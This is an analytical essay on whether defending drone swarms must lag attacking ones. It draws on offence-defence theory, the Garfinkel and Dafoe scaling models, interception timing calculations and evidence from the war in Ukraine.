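# Attack and defence in autonomous drone warfare: whether defending swarms must lag attacking ones, and what a period of exposure would look like

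## What does it mean to say that defending swarms lag behind attacking ones?

Russia and Ukraine have used armed drones in very large numbers since 2022, and they, the United States, China and others are now working on swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with each other and adapt without a human steering each one. One swarm could attack an air base or a power station, and another could defend it. Some argue that the defenders have the harder task. The attackers choose the time, target and direction, while the defenders have to find them and stop nearly all of them, so the defending drones must be technically better than the attacking ones. Better drones take longer to develop, so on this argument defending swarms lag about a generation of technology behind attacking ones, and important assets are exposed in the meantime.

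If that is right, a government could be willing to pay for protection and still find none to buy for some years, and every improvement in attack would reopen the gap. If it is wrong, exposure depends on how early governments order defences and how many they buy, which they can change. Even a defence that stops most attacks may not be enough. In *AI & Drones*, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who has helped develop military drones for Ukraine through several ventures, described to Gardels a hypothetical defence that stops 97% of the Iranian drones and missiles fired over the Strait of Hormuz. The other 3%, or nine out of every 300, can still sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal, after which insurers raise premiums and ships take other routes.

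The argument has no canonical author. It is a reconstruction from separate sources, which do not all agree. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that mature autonomous weapons would be as unstoppable as nuclear ones, though Russell also expected people to try countermeasures such as clouds of counter-drones. The defence analyst Paul Scharre disagreed. Replying to *Slaughterbots*, a film about tiny killer drones by Russell and others, Scharre listed the absence of effective defences among assumptions that ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closest to the argument in print. It argues that defensive uses of AI often need "more sophisticated solutions", more collaboration and continual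 adaptation, but it covers AI in general, with cybersecurity as its model, and has no rule about generations.

Joey Gagnard, a former senior chief warrant officer in the US Army, told The Cipher Brief in late 2025 that at large scale an aggressor with swarm technology would for now have "the decisive advantage". Mike Studeman, a retired rear admiral, said in the same article that the United States would have to be as good at defence as at offence. He was calling for parity, which is considerably less than a generation's lead.

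Some analysts would drop the question. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that the debate over offence and defence misses the real change. It quotes the researcher Jack Watling in support, who says that an army must gather troops both to take ground and to hold it, and that cheap drones make it dangerous to gather them. This objection is strong for troops in the field but much weaker for a refinery or an airfield, which cannot move and needs protection in place when the drones arrive.

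### The main kinds of drone

A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target. The best-known model is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes as 3.5 metres long, made mostly of foam and plywood, with a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms. It costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million. The crew load its route before launch. According to CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, they then lose contact with the standard version, so the enemy has no control link to attack, but nobody can redirect the drone. Russia builds its own version, the Geran, and keeps changing it. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported dozens of jet-powered attack drones in recent daytime raids, and a strike on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 by drones with an autonomous guidance system.

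Short-range piloted drones are far more numerous. Soldiers call them FPVs, for "first-person view", because the pilot steers by the picture from the drone's camera. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that by 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million of them a year, and Ukraine's forces were using more than 200,000 a month on average.

An interceptor drone destroys other drones in flight, by ramming them or exploding beside them. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a defence study for the Center for a New American Security, note that it can wait in the air before an attack comes and tends to cost less than a missile. Ukrainian forces started by ramming FPVs into larger Russian surveillance drones and went on to develop at least five purpose-built interceptors. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that interceptors "need to be faster than the drones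 they are intercepting". This requirement is the starting point of the argument that defending swarms lag behind attacking ones, but it concerns only one property of one kind of defence, since a gun, for example, doesn't have to fly faster than its target.

### What a defender must do, and in how much time

To stop a drone, defenders have to complete a series of steps that soldiers call a kill chain. In Pettyjohn and Campbell's account, sensors first detect an object in the air. The defenders then locate it, track it and establish whether it is hostile. They choose a weapon and use it, check whether the drone is down, and attack again if it is not. They usually have only minutes to do all this.

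Detection is often the hardest step because most air-defence radars are designed to find fast jets at high altitude, and small, slow drones show up poorly on them. Ukraine partly makes up for this with microphones on mobile-phone masts, which pick up the sound of a Shahed's engine. Many soldiers also carry receivers that pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but these can't detect a drone that flies a stored route and transmits nothing. Identification is also difficult in Ukraine because both armies fly the same commercial models.

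The time available is roughly the distance at which the sensors first pick up the drone, divided by its speed. At 180 kilometres an hour a drone covers three kilometres a minute, so a crew that detects it 15 kilometres away has five minutes for every step, including the second attempt. At 540 kilometres an hour the same crew has 100 seconds. Close to the front, where small drones appear late, the time can be even shorter. In *Timelines are measured in seconds*, a sales director at L3Harris, an American company that sells counter-drone equipment, told Shephard that the time available is counted in seconds.

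A larger attack also uses up the defender's time. Suppose each engagement takes 20 seconds and the defence can run four at once. It can then complete at most 60 engagements in five minutes, or 20 in 100 seconds. If more drones arrive than that, the defence is saturated and the rest pass untouched. The defender can raise the limit by placing sensors further out or buying more launchers, and neither requires better technology than the attacker's.

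Drones can also get through without saturation, even when the defence has time to engage every target. On 17 October 2023, Iranian-backed militias sent two one-way attack drones at al-Asad, an air base in Iraq with American troops. The defenders shot down one and damaged the other, which still got through and injured several soldiers.

### Whether any swarm exists yet

Journalists and officials often call any large group of drones a swarm. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov classes a hundred drones that take off together and fly set routes as a large salvo. If the routes are synchronised, the attack may look coordinated from the ground, but planners did the coordinating beforehand and the drones exchange no information. Drones become a swarm when they share information in flight, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Scharre similarly told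 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones that each find a target independently are very different from 10,000 that work together.

Drones on fixed routes do not react when they meet an unexpected air-defence battery, but a swarm could. Stacie Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that the whole group might then revise its plan with no human involved.

Emma Bates and S. Ryan Quick (2025) interviewed at least a hundred specialists to find out whether anyone had built such a swarm and fought with it. "We have seen no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere," they wrote in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, published on War on the Rocks in August 2025. Thirteen months later, *NATO Drones*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (Fink and Westlake, 2026), appeared under the line that Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems".

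The two articles contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Under Bates and Quick's strict test, a swarm must have no central controller or lead drone, must keep a common picture of the situation over short-range links, and must jointly decide what to do next at machine speed. This excludes Chinese light shows, drones that follow a leader, and a hundred drones under one person's control. Fink and Westlake describe linked drones whose software uses position, payload and chances of survival to work out which drone is best placed to continue, while an operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They call this coordinated autonomy, and they claim less in the text than the headline does, writing that Ukraine is "already developing this model in combat".

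So most of the disagreement is about how to use a word, and each side has a commercial interest in its own usage. Bates heads a start-up that licenses the kind of distributed software the article urges the Pentagon to buy. Fink is the American chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-US company whose software coordinates drones at the front, and the article acknowledges its authors develop such systems.

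The factual question is whether drones in combat reassign tasks among themselves without a leader, and how many do so at a time. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's global chief executive, defines a swarm in nearly the same strict way as Bates and Quick. In an interview that Kryzhanivska (2026) summarised in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, he said that one swarm can now include up to 690 drones, but that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread. The groups reported in combat are much smaller. Veselov, in Militarnyi, finds "elements of real swarm behavior" in Swarmer's Styx system, in groups of three, eight or at most twenty-five. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late 2025 that Ukrainian units had used Swarmer's system more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. Fink and Westlake's much larger figure, more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, counts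 missions that Swarmer's software supported, not swarm attacks.

Officials and outside analysts mostly favour the cautious reading. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* that swarms are "in the testing phase". Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for today's technology and finds that swarms are not being used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of drones that carry cargo to the front, without calling them swarms. Software calculates routes for the whole group and prevents collisions, the drones fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes.

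The evidence is thinner on the Russian side. The Ukrainian analyst Anatolii Khrapchynskyi said in RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026) that Russian drones now change their routes in flight using mesh links, in which each drone relays signals for the others. Veselov accepts that some decoys may relay signals but sees no public evidence of Shaheds that redistribute targets among themselves. The autonomous guidance in the December strike on Kyiv is different from coordination between drones, since a drone can find its own target without responding to its neighbours.

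Claims of a first swarm also predate this war. Israel reported one in Gaza in 2021, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. As of December 2026, it seems that small, partly coordinated groups of drones fight in Ukraine and that nobody has shown a large swarm in combat. The war has produced a great deal of evidence about mass attacks and piloted drones, but the only evidence about swarms fighting each other comes from simulations and trials.

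### Three claims in one word

People who say that defence "lags" may mean that defenders invent countermeasures later, that those countermeasures must be technically superior to work at all, or that defenders need longer to deploy them everywhere they are needed. Each can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

One could test for late invention by measuring, for earlier weapons, the time from the first effective attack to the first effective counter. Long gaps in many cases, even where the defender had warning, would support the claim, while counters that existed before the attack would count against it. Drones offer at least two possible examples of such early counters. According to RUSI, developers demonstrated interceptor drones against other drones nearly a decade before Ukraine used them. The Cipher Brief reported that in August 2025 the American company Epirus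 brought down 49 small quadcopters at once with its Leonidas microwave weapon in a test in Indiana. No army had yet faced a swarm of that size. The Leonidas result deserves some caution, because Pettyjohn and Campbell complain that American tests of counter-drone prototypes often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones. Still, in neither case does the defence appear to have been invented too late.

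Required superiority is the strongest of the claims and the only one that would make the delay unavoidable, since foresight and money could in principle prevent the delays the others describe. It predicts that a defence whose drones are only as good as the attacker's should collapse, even if it has more of them. The claim fails in its general form if equally good drones can hold off an attack, or if larger numbers, better positions or ordinary guns can make up the difference.

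Simulations can test this directly, and early results are mixed. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found a threshold in its model. When the defenders' weapons fell below a critical range, the attacking swarm behaved as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. But Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, raised a defending swarm's estimated success against evasive intruders from 94.6% to 96.8% by changing only its tactics. Defenders can also lead in one property without having newer technology. An interceptor, for example, can be faster than a Shahed because it does not have to carry a heavy warhead for a thousand kilometres. A threshold in one property would therefore support the argument as people usually put it only if the lead that defenders need took years to develop.

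Slow coverage is a delay in protecting all the sites that might be attacked. An attacker can concentrate on one site, but a defender who doesn't know which one has to equip them all, train the crews and keep them supplied. Even a defence that arrived as early as the attack and was just as good could leave most sites unprotected for years. Evidence for this claim would be a working counter whose installation trailed behind, with a delay that grew with the number of sites. Evidence against it would be a country that protected its most important sites quickly, or an attacker that needed just as long to build up enough drones to exploit the gaps.

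American experience only partly fits the claim. The Pentagon has "lagged behind the drone threat", in Pettyjohn and Campbell's words, since the Islamic State began attacking US forces with drones in 2016. It funded prototypes but bought few of them at scale, and its spending jumped in 2018 and 2023, each time after a surprise. But ordering late would cause a lag even if there were few sites to defend. A government that ordered early and in quantity but still fell behind would settle the point.

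Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told a NATO audience in July 2025 that no member country he knew of could defend its cities against 200 to 300 Shaheds every day of the week. This was his judgement, and he gave no measurements to support it. Even if he is right, the reason could be too few interceptors, too many cities to defend, or orders placed too late, and only the second is a problem of coverage.

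## What does it mean for a technology to favour attack or defence?

Anyone who claims that defence lags attack needs a way to compare how hard the two are. Political scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly in relation to armies and borders, under the name of offence-defence theory. Its central concept is the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. George Quester published an early book on it in 1977, and Robert Jervis published the classic article a year later. Jervis tied the balance to the security dilemma, in which the weapons one country buys for its own safety make its neighbours less safe. When attack is easier, the neighbours have more to fear and stronger reasons to arm or strike first.

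In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) built this into a general claim that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Not everyone accepts this claim. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, for example, presents a model in which states fare best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle, rather than when attack is easiest. Someone who doubts Van Evera's claim about war can still use the measure it rests on.

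### A ratio of costs

The usual measure is the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender has spent. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from Sean Lynn-Jones in which a state must spend $3 million to successfully attack a state that has spent $1 million on defence, which gives a balance of 3:1. A new weapon that let the same attack succeed for $2 million would shift the balance towards attack, although attacking would still cost twice as much as defending. People who say that a technology favours attack often mean only a shift of this kind. Van Evera uses "offense dominant" in the same relative sense, because he thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending.

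Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the ratio slightly differently, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This allows the ratio to vary with the size of the defence. Lynn-Jones's wording implies that if $3 million of forces is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and there is no reason why that should be true.

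Attackers usually use drones to destroy something rather than to take territory, so the ratio needs a different test of success. Suppose an attacker has to send $2 million worth of drones for an even chance of wrecking a transformer station, and the defender has spent $4 million on protecting it. The ratio is 1:2, which favours the attacker. An attacker who wanted to be nearly certain of success would have to send more, so the ratio depends on the result the attacker wants.

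The investment ratio differs from the cost-exchange ratio often quoted in news reports, which compares the price of one attacking weapon with the cost of stopping it. The investment ratio also includes the radars, the crews and the interceptors at the station that were never launched. Neither ratio includes the value of what the defender is protecting. If losing the station would cost $100 million, defending it can make sense at 1:2 and at much worse ratios.

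Jervis counted the advantage of moving first as a second part of the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann separate it from the investment ratio, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do the same. The investment ratio concerns what a given result costs, while first-strike advantage is what a country gains by attacking before its opponent does. Two countries might have air bases that are cheap to defend when the crews expect an attack but impossible to defend when they don't. Over a long war the ratio would favour defence, but each country would have a strong reason to strike on the first day.

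The two are still connected, as Van Evera shows with the example of a surprise attack that turns a force ratio of 1:2 into 2:1. The surprise decides the war if conquest takes a 1.5:1 advantage, but achieves little if it takes 3:1.

### What the critics say

Critics have disputed the theory for decades. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists their usual objections and finds many of them unpersuasive. Several of these objections matter for drones.

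Nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, though theorists have tried. According to Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, they have generally agreed that technologies which increase mobility favour attack and those which increase firepower favour defence, a rule he traces to Quester among others. Attackers have to travel, whereas defenders can wait and shoot. Drones fit this rule badly. A Shahed needs mobility to reach its target, but an interceptor drone needs it just as much to catch the Shahed. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones because they do not have to move. That is true of a gun beside a runway but not of an interceptor. He also points out that tactical defence can support a strategic offensive. Interceptors that protect an invading column from drones, for example, help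 the invasion.

The investment ratio avoids this objection because it does not require classifying weapons as offensive or defensive. It compares the cost of attack with the cost of defence when each side uses whatever works best, so the same drone can count towards both costs. However, this makes it harder to tell which technology caused a shift in the ratio.

Stephen Biddle objects that battle outcomes also depend on force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. Troops who disperse and take cover may survive weapons that would destroy a careless army with the same equipment. A ratio calculated from a battle would then reflect skill as much as technology. Biddle has also argued that the ratio is impossible to measure, and Blagden notes that such critics prefer more concrete quantities, such as attackers lost per defender or per unit of territory taken.

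Glaser, Goddard and colleagues debated the theory in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (1998), an exchange of letters. By Lynn-Jones's account, two of the critics complained that Glaser and Kaufmann had confused the offence-defence balance with power and skill. Glaser and Kaufmann try to exclude skill by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. That assumption is reasonable for finding out what a technology allows, but it is a poor guide to how long real assets will be exposed, because real defenders order equipment late and train badly. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's framework to Taiwan, with force employment as one of four indicators. They find that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence only under certain conditions, including resilient production and a change of doctrine.

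Van Evera, by contrast, defined the balance to include almost everything, including geography, alliances and social structure. Critics replied that this makes his main prediction, that countries attack more when the balance favours offence, circular, because the balance then covers everything that makes conquest easy. The narrower, technological sense is more useful for a question about drones. Other critics tested the theory against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars and found that it failed. Those results count against the theory's predictions about war more than against the idea that one can compare the costs of attack and defence.

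The remaining objection is that the theory grew out of land warfare. Blagden agrees that most of the literature is about land warfare but thinks the idea also applies at sea, in the air and elsewhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe address the problem by defining each balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. There are therefore many balances, and Lynn-Jones likewise advised scholars in 2001 to stop looking for a single one. The same drones can favour defence in one task, such as holding a trench, and attack in another, such as hitting a power station.

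The traditional military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of assault does not carry over to drones fighting each other in the air. The rule is based largely on defenders fighting from behind cover while attackers cross open ground, and in the air neither side has that advantage.

### What happens when both sides buy more

Suppose that the attacker and the defender both double their forces. It seems natural to expect that nothing changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why this can be wrong, using what economists call a contest success function. It takes two numbers, the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and gives the success S that the attacker can expect:

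E[S] = F(A, D)

Success can be the number of drones that reach a target, the damage they do or anything else one chooses to count. The paper then examines how F changes as A and D grow together. In its models, the attacker gains at first, because a small defence leaves gaps on which the attacker can concentrate. Later the defender can cover every point, and the attacker's gains shrink. The paper calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and the later phase "defensive saturation". "Full coverage" is a clearer name for that phase here, because saturation in drone warfare normally means overwhelming a defence.

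Their main example is an invasion. The defender holds a line with ten points where the attacker might strike. Force beyond one unit adds nothing at any point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker sends a full unit to as many points as it can.

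With two units on each side, for instance, every point has 0.2 units of defenders. The attacker fills two points. At each, the defenders cancel out twice their own strength, or 0.4 units, and the other 0.6 get through, for a total of 1.2. The first four columns below apply this calculation to forces of one to five units. The last column uses the same rules to give the attacking force needed to push one unit through a defence of that size.

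| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Getting through at each attacked point | Total getting through | Attackers needed to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

The total rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and then falls to zero. The investment ratio also changes. To get one unit past a defence of one unit, the attacker has to spend 1.4 times as much as the defender, compared with 0.9 times against two units and 1.25 times against four. The weapons are the same in every row, so a country in this model can go through a period of exposure even when its equipment is neither late nor inferior.

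How bad that period looks depends on whether one counts the share of the attacking force that gets through or the absolute amount. The share falls throughout, from 80% to 60%, 40%, 20% and zero, so a general who cares about losses would find attack becoming less attractive from the start. The situation worsens before it improves only when measured by the absolute amount, which is usually what matters for a refinery or a loaded tanker.

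The pattern does not seem to depend on the model being simple. In 1991, Biddle and others built a model with several dozen parameters, and it also predicts that increasing the size of forces helps the attacker when forces are small and the defender when they are large. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax their own assumptions one at a time and find the same mechanism. They also see it in the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used deception to make the German army guard many possible beaches, and landed where they could outnumber it. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany might have held every beach where it thought a landing was plausible.

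### Why missiles and swarms may differ

Garfinkel and Dafoe then ask whether the pattern would hold in the air. They first take a warship that defends itself only with missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of hitting the missile it aims at, each attacking missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship, and the defender divides its interceptors evenly. The expected number of hits is

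E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P, the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, is 80%, and every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. The share that gets through stays at a fifth, but the ship suffers ten times the damage, so continued equal growth on both sides helps the attacker. To keep the hits from a hundred missiles down to two, the defender would need between two and three interceptors for each missile instead of one.

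The only defence would be interceptors packed so densely that every path to the ship ran into one. The authors doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. A ship can also carry and launch only a limited number.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think full coverage is more plausible for drones than for missiles, although a defending drone, like a missile interceptor, tries to destroy an attacker before it arrives. Their reasons are that drones in a swarm could coordinate their movements closely, hover in one region of the sky, and each deal with several attackers in turn. They conclude that it is "plausible but far from certain" that swarms will follow the same path as invasions. They wrote this in 2019, when they knew of no military swarm in development that was designed to carry weapons.

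Today's interceptors only partly meet these hopes. They can wait in the air for a while, but most are destroyed when they intercept a drone, so they can stop at most one each. In that respect they are more like the missiles in the formula than the reusable defenders that Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine. Guns and microwave weapons can engage one drone after another, but a defence that relies on them is no longer a swarm, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say their result is less directly relevant if such weapons do most of the defending.

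### Is a fully covered point safe?

The paper gives four conditions that together are enough to make the attacker's advantage rise and then fall. For the attacker to gain at first, it must be able to find points where it is much stronger than the defender, and success at one point must contribute to the overall outcome. For the gains to disappear later, the defender must be able to cover every point fully, and a fully covered point must let almost nothing through.

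Drones easily meet the condition about gaps, because no country can guard every substation. In the model, however, the defender has no warning of where the attack will fall and receives no reinforcements during the battle. A defender with distant sensors can get early warning and send fast interceptors from one site to another, so a single base covers several sites and the gaps shrink.

Whether a single successful strike matters depends on the target. One drone can set a loaded tanker on fire. An electricity grid with spare transformers and several routes for the current may lose one station with no noticeable effect, so an attacker would need many successes to disrupt it. Spare capacity therefore weakens the attacker's early advantage, even though it doesn't stop any drones.

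The force needed for full coverage depends on how many points must be defended. In the invasion model, the defender needs five units to be safe at ten points, and would need fifty for a hundred. The number of approaches to a single ship may be manageable. Across a country with thousands of sites worth attacking, full coverage could cost more than any government would pay, and the defender would stay on the part of the curve that favours the attacker. The defender would also have to keep paying, because a drone protects an approach only while it is there and working. This differs from software, to which Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply their model, where a flaw is no longer a threat once the defender has found and repaired it.

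The weakest condition is that a fully covered point is safe. This is an assumption of the invasion model, which sets the breakthrough ratio at 2:1. If a defending drone must be better than the one it faces, as some believe, then the ratio between equally good drones is below 1:1, and one unit of defenders stops less than one unit of attackers. If the ratio is 0.8:1 and the rest of the model stays the same, three units get through when each side has five. When each side has ten, every point has all the defenders it can hold, and two units still get through. More drones of the same kind cannot help after that, because there is no room for them. The defender would need better drones or a different weapon.

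So the model offers no evidence against the claim of required superiority. It starts from the assumption that the claim is false.

The paper requires a covered point to let through "approximately zero" drones, but a defence that always stops the same share, such as the 97% in Schmidt's example, lets more through as attacks grow. To keep that number near zero, each drone's chance of getting through has to fall faster than the number of drones rises. That might happen if defenders could fire several times at each drone or learn from each miss. It does not happen with one interceptor per drone and a fixed chance of a hit, and the missile formula then applies.

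### How long the attacker's advantage would last

If the conditions hold, enough investment ends the attacker's advantage. This is the closest the theory comes to describing a period of exposure, but it gives no dates, because the horizontal axis shows quantities of force, not years. The model also has only one round, in which both sides use everything they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that several rounds would not change the pattern, though they have not explored this in depth. An attacker that can return every night while the defender is still replacing its interceptors might do better than it would in a single round.

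Converting these quantities into years requires production rates. If both sides in the invasion example start with one unit and double every year, they reach five units, the level at which nothing gets through, after about two years and four months. If each side instead adds one unit every two years, they take eight years. A defender that stops at three units remains exposed permanently.

Equal growth is also only an assumption. If the attacker expands to six units while the defender has two, 3.6 units get through, three times as many as when both have two. A defender that reaches five units first is safe whatever the attacker does, because no more than one unit can attack any point at once. In this model, exposure depends on how much the defender buys and how soon. That fits the claim of slow coverage better than the claim that defending drones must be superior.

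All this holds only while the weapons stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative changes in armed forces. The first dreadnought battleships were a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think they can say something about the effects of growth in numbers, but they expect the effects of new kinds of weapon to be much harder to predict, partly because armies discover the right tactics by trial and error. Before 1914, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defence.

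Drones are changing in both ways at once. Factories turn out more of them every month, and engineers keep making them faster and harder to jam. If a new attack drone reduced the breakthrough ratio in the invasion example from 2 to 1.25, the defender would need eight units to be safe instead of five. A defender that had just bought five would be exposed again.

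## Why might a defending drone need to be better than the drone it must stop?

The invasion model cannot show whether defending drones must be better than the drones they stop. People who believe they must be can give five reasons. The attacker picks the time and place. The defender starts late, has to hit a moving target, and must first tell armed drones from decoys and airliners. The attacker may also need only a few drones to get through. Each reason is at least partly true, but it justifies better defending drones only if more drones or earlier warning would not work as well.

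### Choosing the time and place

In the invasion model, the attacker gained by concentrating on a few points. Contributors to an online forum debated whether a swarm could do the same against fixed defences. One argued that turrets fixed to the ground will always be cheaper or more powerful than weapons that fly, so a swarm that attacks defences of equal cost is bound to fail. Another agreed that defenders get more for their money, but said they have to spread out their immobile weapons, while the enemy can concentrate its attack.

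Suppose a gun site can beat drones that cost three times as much as the site. A defender who divides a budget equally among ten sites can beat drones worth three tenths of that budget at each one. An attacker with the same budget who sends every drone at one site has more than three times what it needs. To hold, the site would have to beat drones that cost ten times as much as it did. The attacker wins even though its weapons are much less cost-effective, and the defender could fix the problem by buying more guns or defending fewer sites.

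Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a study by the British defence institute RUSI, reported that Russia cannot defend everywhere and instead concentrates radars, missiles and guns around key targets, where it can shoot down most of Ukraine's long-range drones.

Interceptor drones also ease the problem because they can fly to where the attack is. Butterworth-Hayes lists the Ukrainian Zerov-8 interceptor as having a combat radius of 20 kilometres. At top speed it needs almost four minutes to fly that far, during which an ordinary Shahed covers 11 kilometres. The interceptor can therefore use its full radius only if the warning comes early.

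### Starting late

Suppose that sensors detect a drone at distance R from an asset, flying straight at it at speed v. The defenders need a time T to track it, identify it and launch. An interceptor then takes off from the asset at speed u and flies to meet the drone. They meet at a distance x from the asset:

x = u × (R − vT) / (u + v)

The part in brackets is the distance the attacker still has to cover when the interceptor takes off. If the two drones are equally fast, they meet halfway, so an interceptor can reach its target from the front without being faster.

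A defender might detect a drone 10 kilometres from an asset and, 60 seconds later, launch an interceptor from the asset at 80 metres per second (288 km/h). An ordinary Shahed flying at 50 metres per second would cover 3 kilometres before the launch, and the interceptor would meet it 4.3 kilometres from the asset. A drone flying at 140 metres per second (504 km/h), about as fast as Russia's jet-powered versions of the Shahed, would cover 8.4 kilometres before the launch, and the interceptor would meet it less than 600 metres from the asset.

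| Attacker (m/s) | Interceptor (m/s) | Detection (km) | Delay (s) | Meeting point (km from asset) | Time left if the interceptor misses (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 4.3 | 86 |
| 140 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 140 | 160 | 10 | 60 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 140 | no limit | 10 | 60 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 140 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.6 | 26 |
| 140 | 160 | 10 | 15 | 4.2 | 30 |
| 140 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 4.2 | 30 |

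Doubling the interceptor's speed moves the meeting point less than 300 metres farther out. Even an infinitely fast interceptor could not meet the drone more than 1.6 kilometres out, because the drone is already that close when the interceptor takes off. Detecting the drone at 20 kilometres instead of 10 almost restores the original meeting point of 4.3 kilometres with the old interceptor. Shortening the delay also helps a great deal, but even with no delay the old interceptor would meet the drone just short of that distance.

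The same calculation gives the maximum distance between a launcher and the asset it protects. The interceptor has 140 seconds after take-off to reach the asset against the slow drone, so it can come from 11 kilometres away, but only 11 seconds against the fast one, which limits it to 900 metres. A launcher that could cover a whole town against ordinary Shaheds might cover only a single factory against jet-powered ones. Doubling the interceptor's speed would double the distance against the fast drone, but detecting the drone at 20 kilometres would increase it sevenfold.

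Reports from Ukraine differ on how much less time defenders have against faster drones. A company press release, *British-Ukrainian interceptor 'Griffen' successfully intercepts Russian kamikaze drone* (sUAS News, 2026), puts the time left for detection and identification at nearly half of what it was. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports a fall from about a minute to as little as six seconds for the mobile teams that shoot at drones from the ground. The fixed delay could account for much of the difference. In the example, the fast drone arrives in 71 seconds instead of 200, about two thirds less. But after the 60-second delay, the defenders have 11 seconds left instead of 140.

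A defender can gain time by moving its sensors outwards, keeping some interceptors in the air, or deciding in advance what its crews may shoot at. Defenders with sensors along the route get plenty of warning of a drone that has to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended territory. A town just behind the front lacks that depth, so the interceptors' late start is much harder to overcome.

### Hitting something that moves

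A power station stays where it is, so a drone with its coordinates only has to navigate there. An interceptor has to find and hit a moving object a few metres wide. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) explain in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* that a ground radar can typically guide an interceptor to within a few hundred metres of its target, but the final approach needs accuracy of about a metre. The interceptor usually has to make that approach using its own camera.

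Researchers simulated thousands of interceptions to see what makes the final approach fail. The target's speed had little effect over most of the range they tried, but its acceleration mattered a lot. Against the most strongly accelerating targets, a neural network they had trained succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 54% and 62% for two conventional guidance methods. The angle of approach mattered even more. The network succeeded 83% of the time from behind, 58% head-on and 47% at an angle of 45 degrees.

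These results offer some support for the claim that interceptors must be faster. A slower interceptor can meet a drone from the front, but it can't chase it from behind, where the hit rate was highest, or turn round and try again after a miss. But the network had trained mostly on chases from behind, so better training might narrow the gap. Manufacturers do build in a speed margin. The Zerov-8 flies at 326 km/h, about a fifth faster than the fastest targets it is meant for, which fly at 270 km/h. The P1-SUN, another Ukrainian interceptor, reaches about 350 km/h and can destroy a Shahed by ramming it, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Economist. According to the same article, Russia was already testing jet-powered drones that no interceptor of the time could chase.

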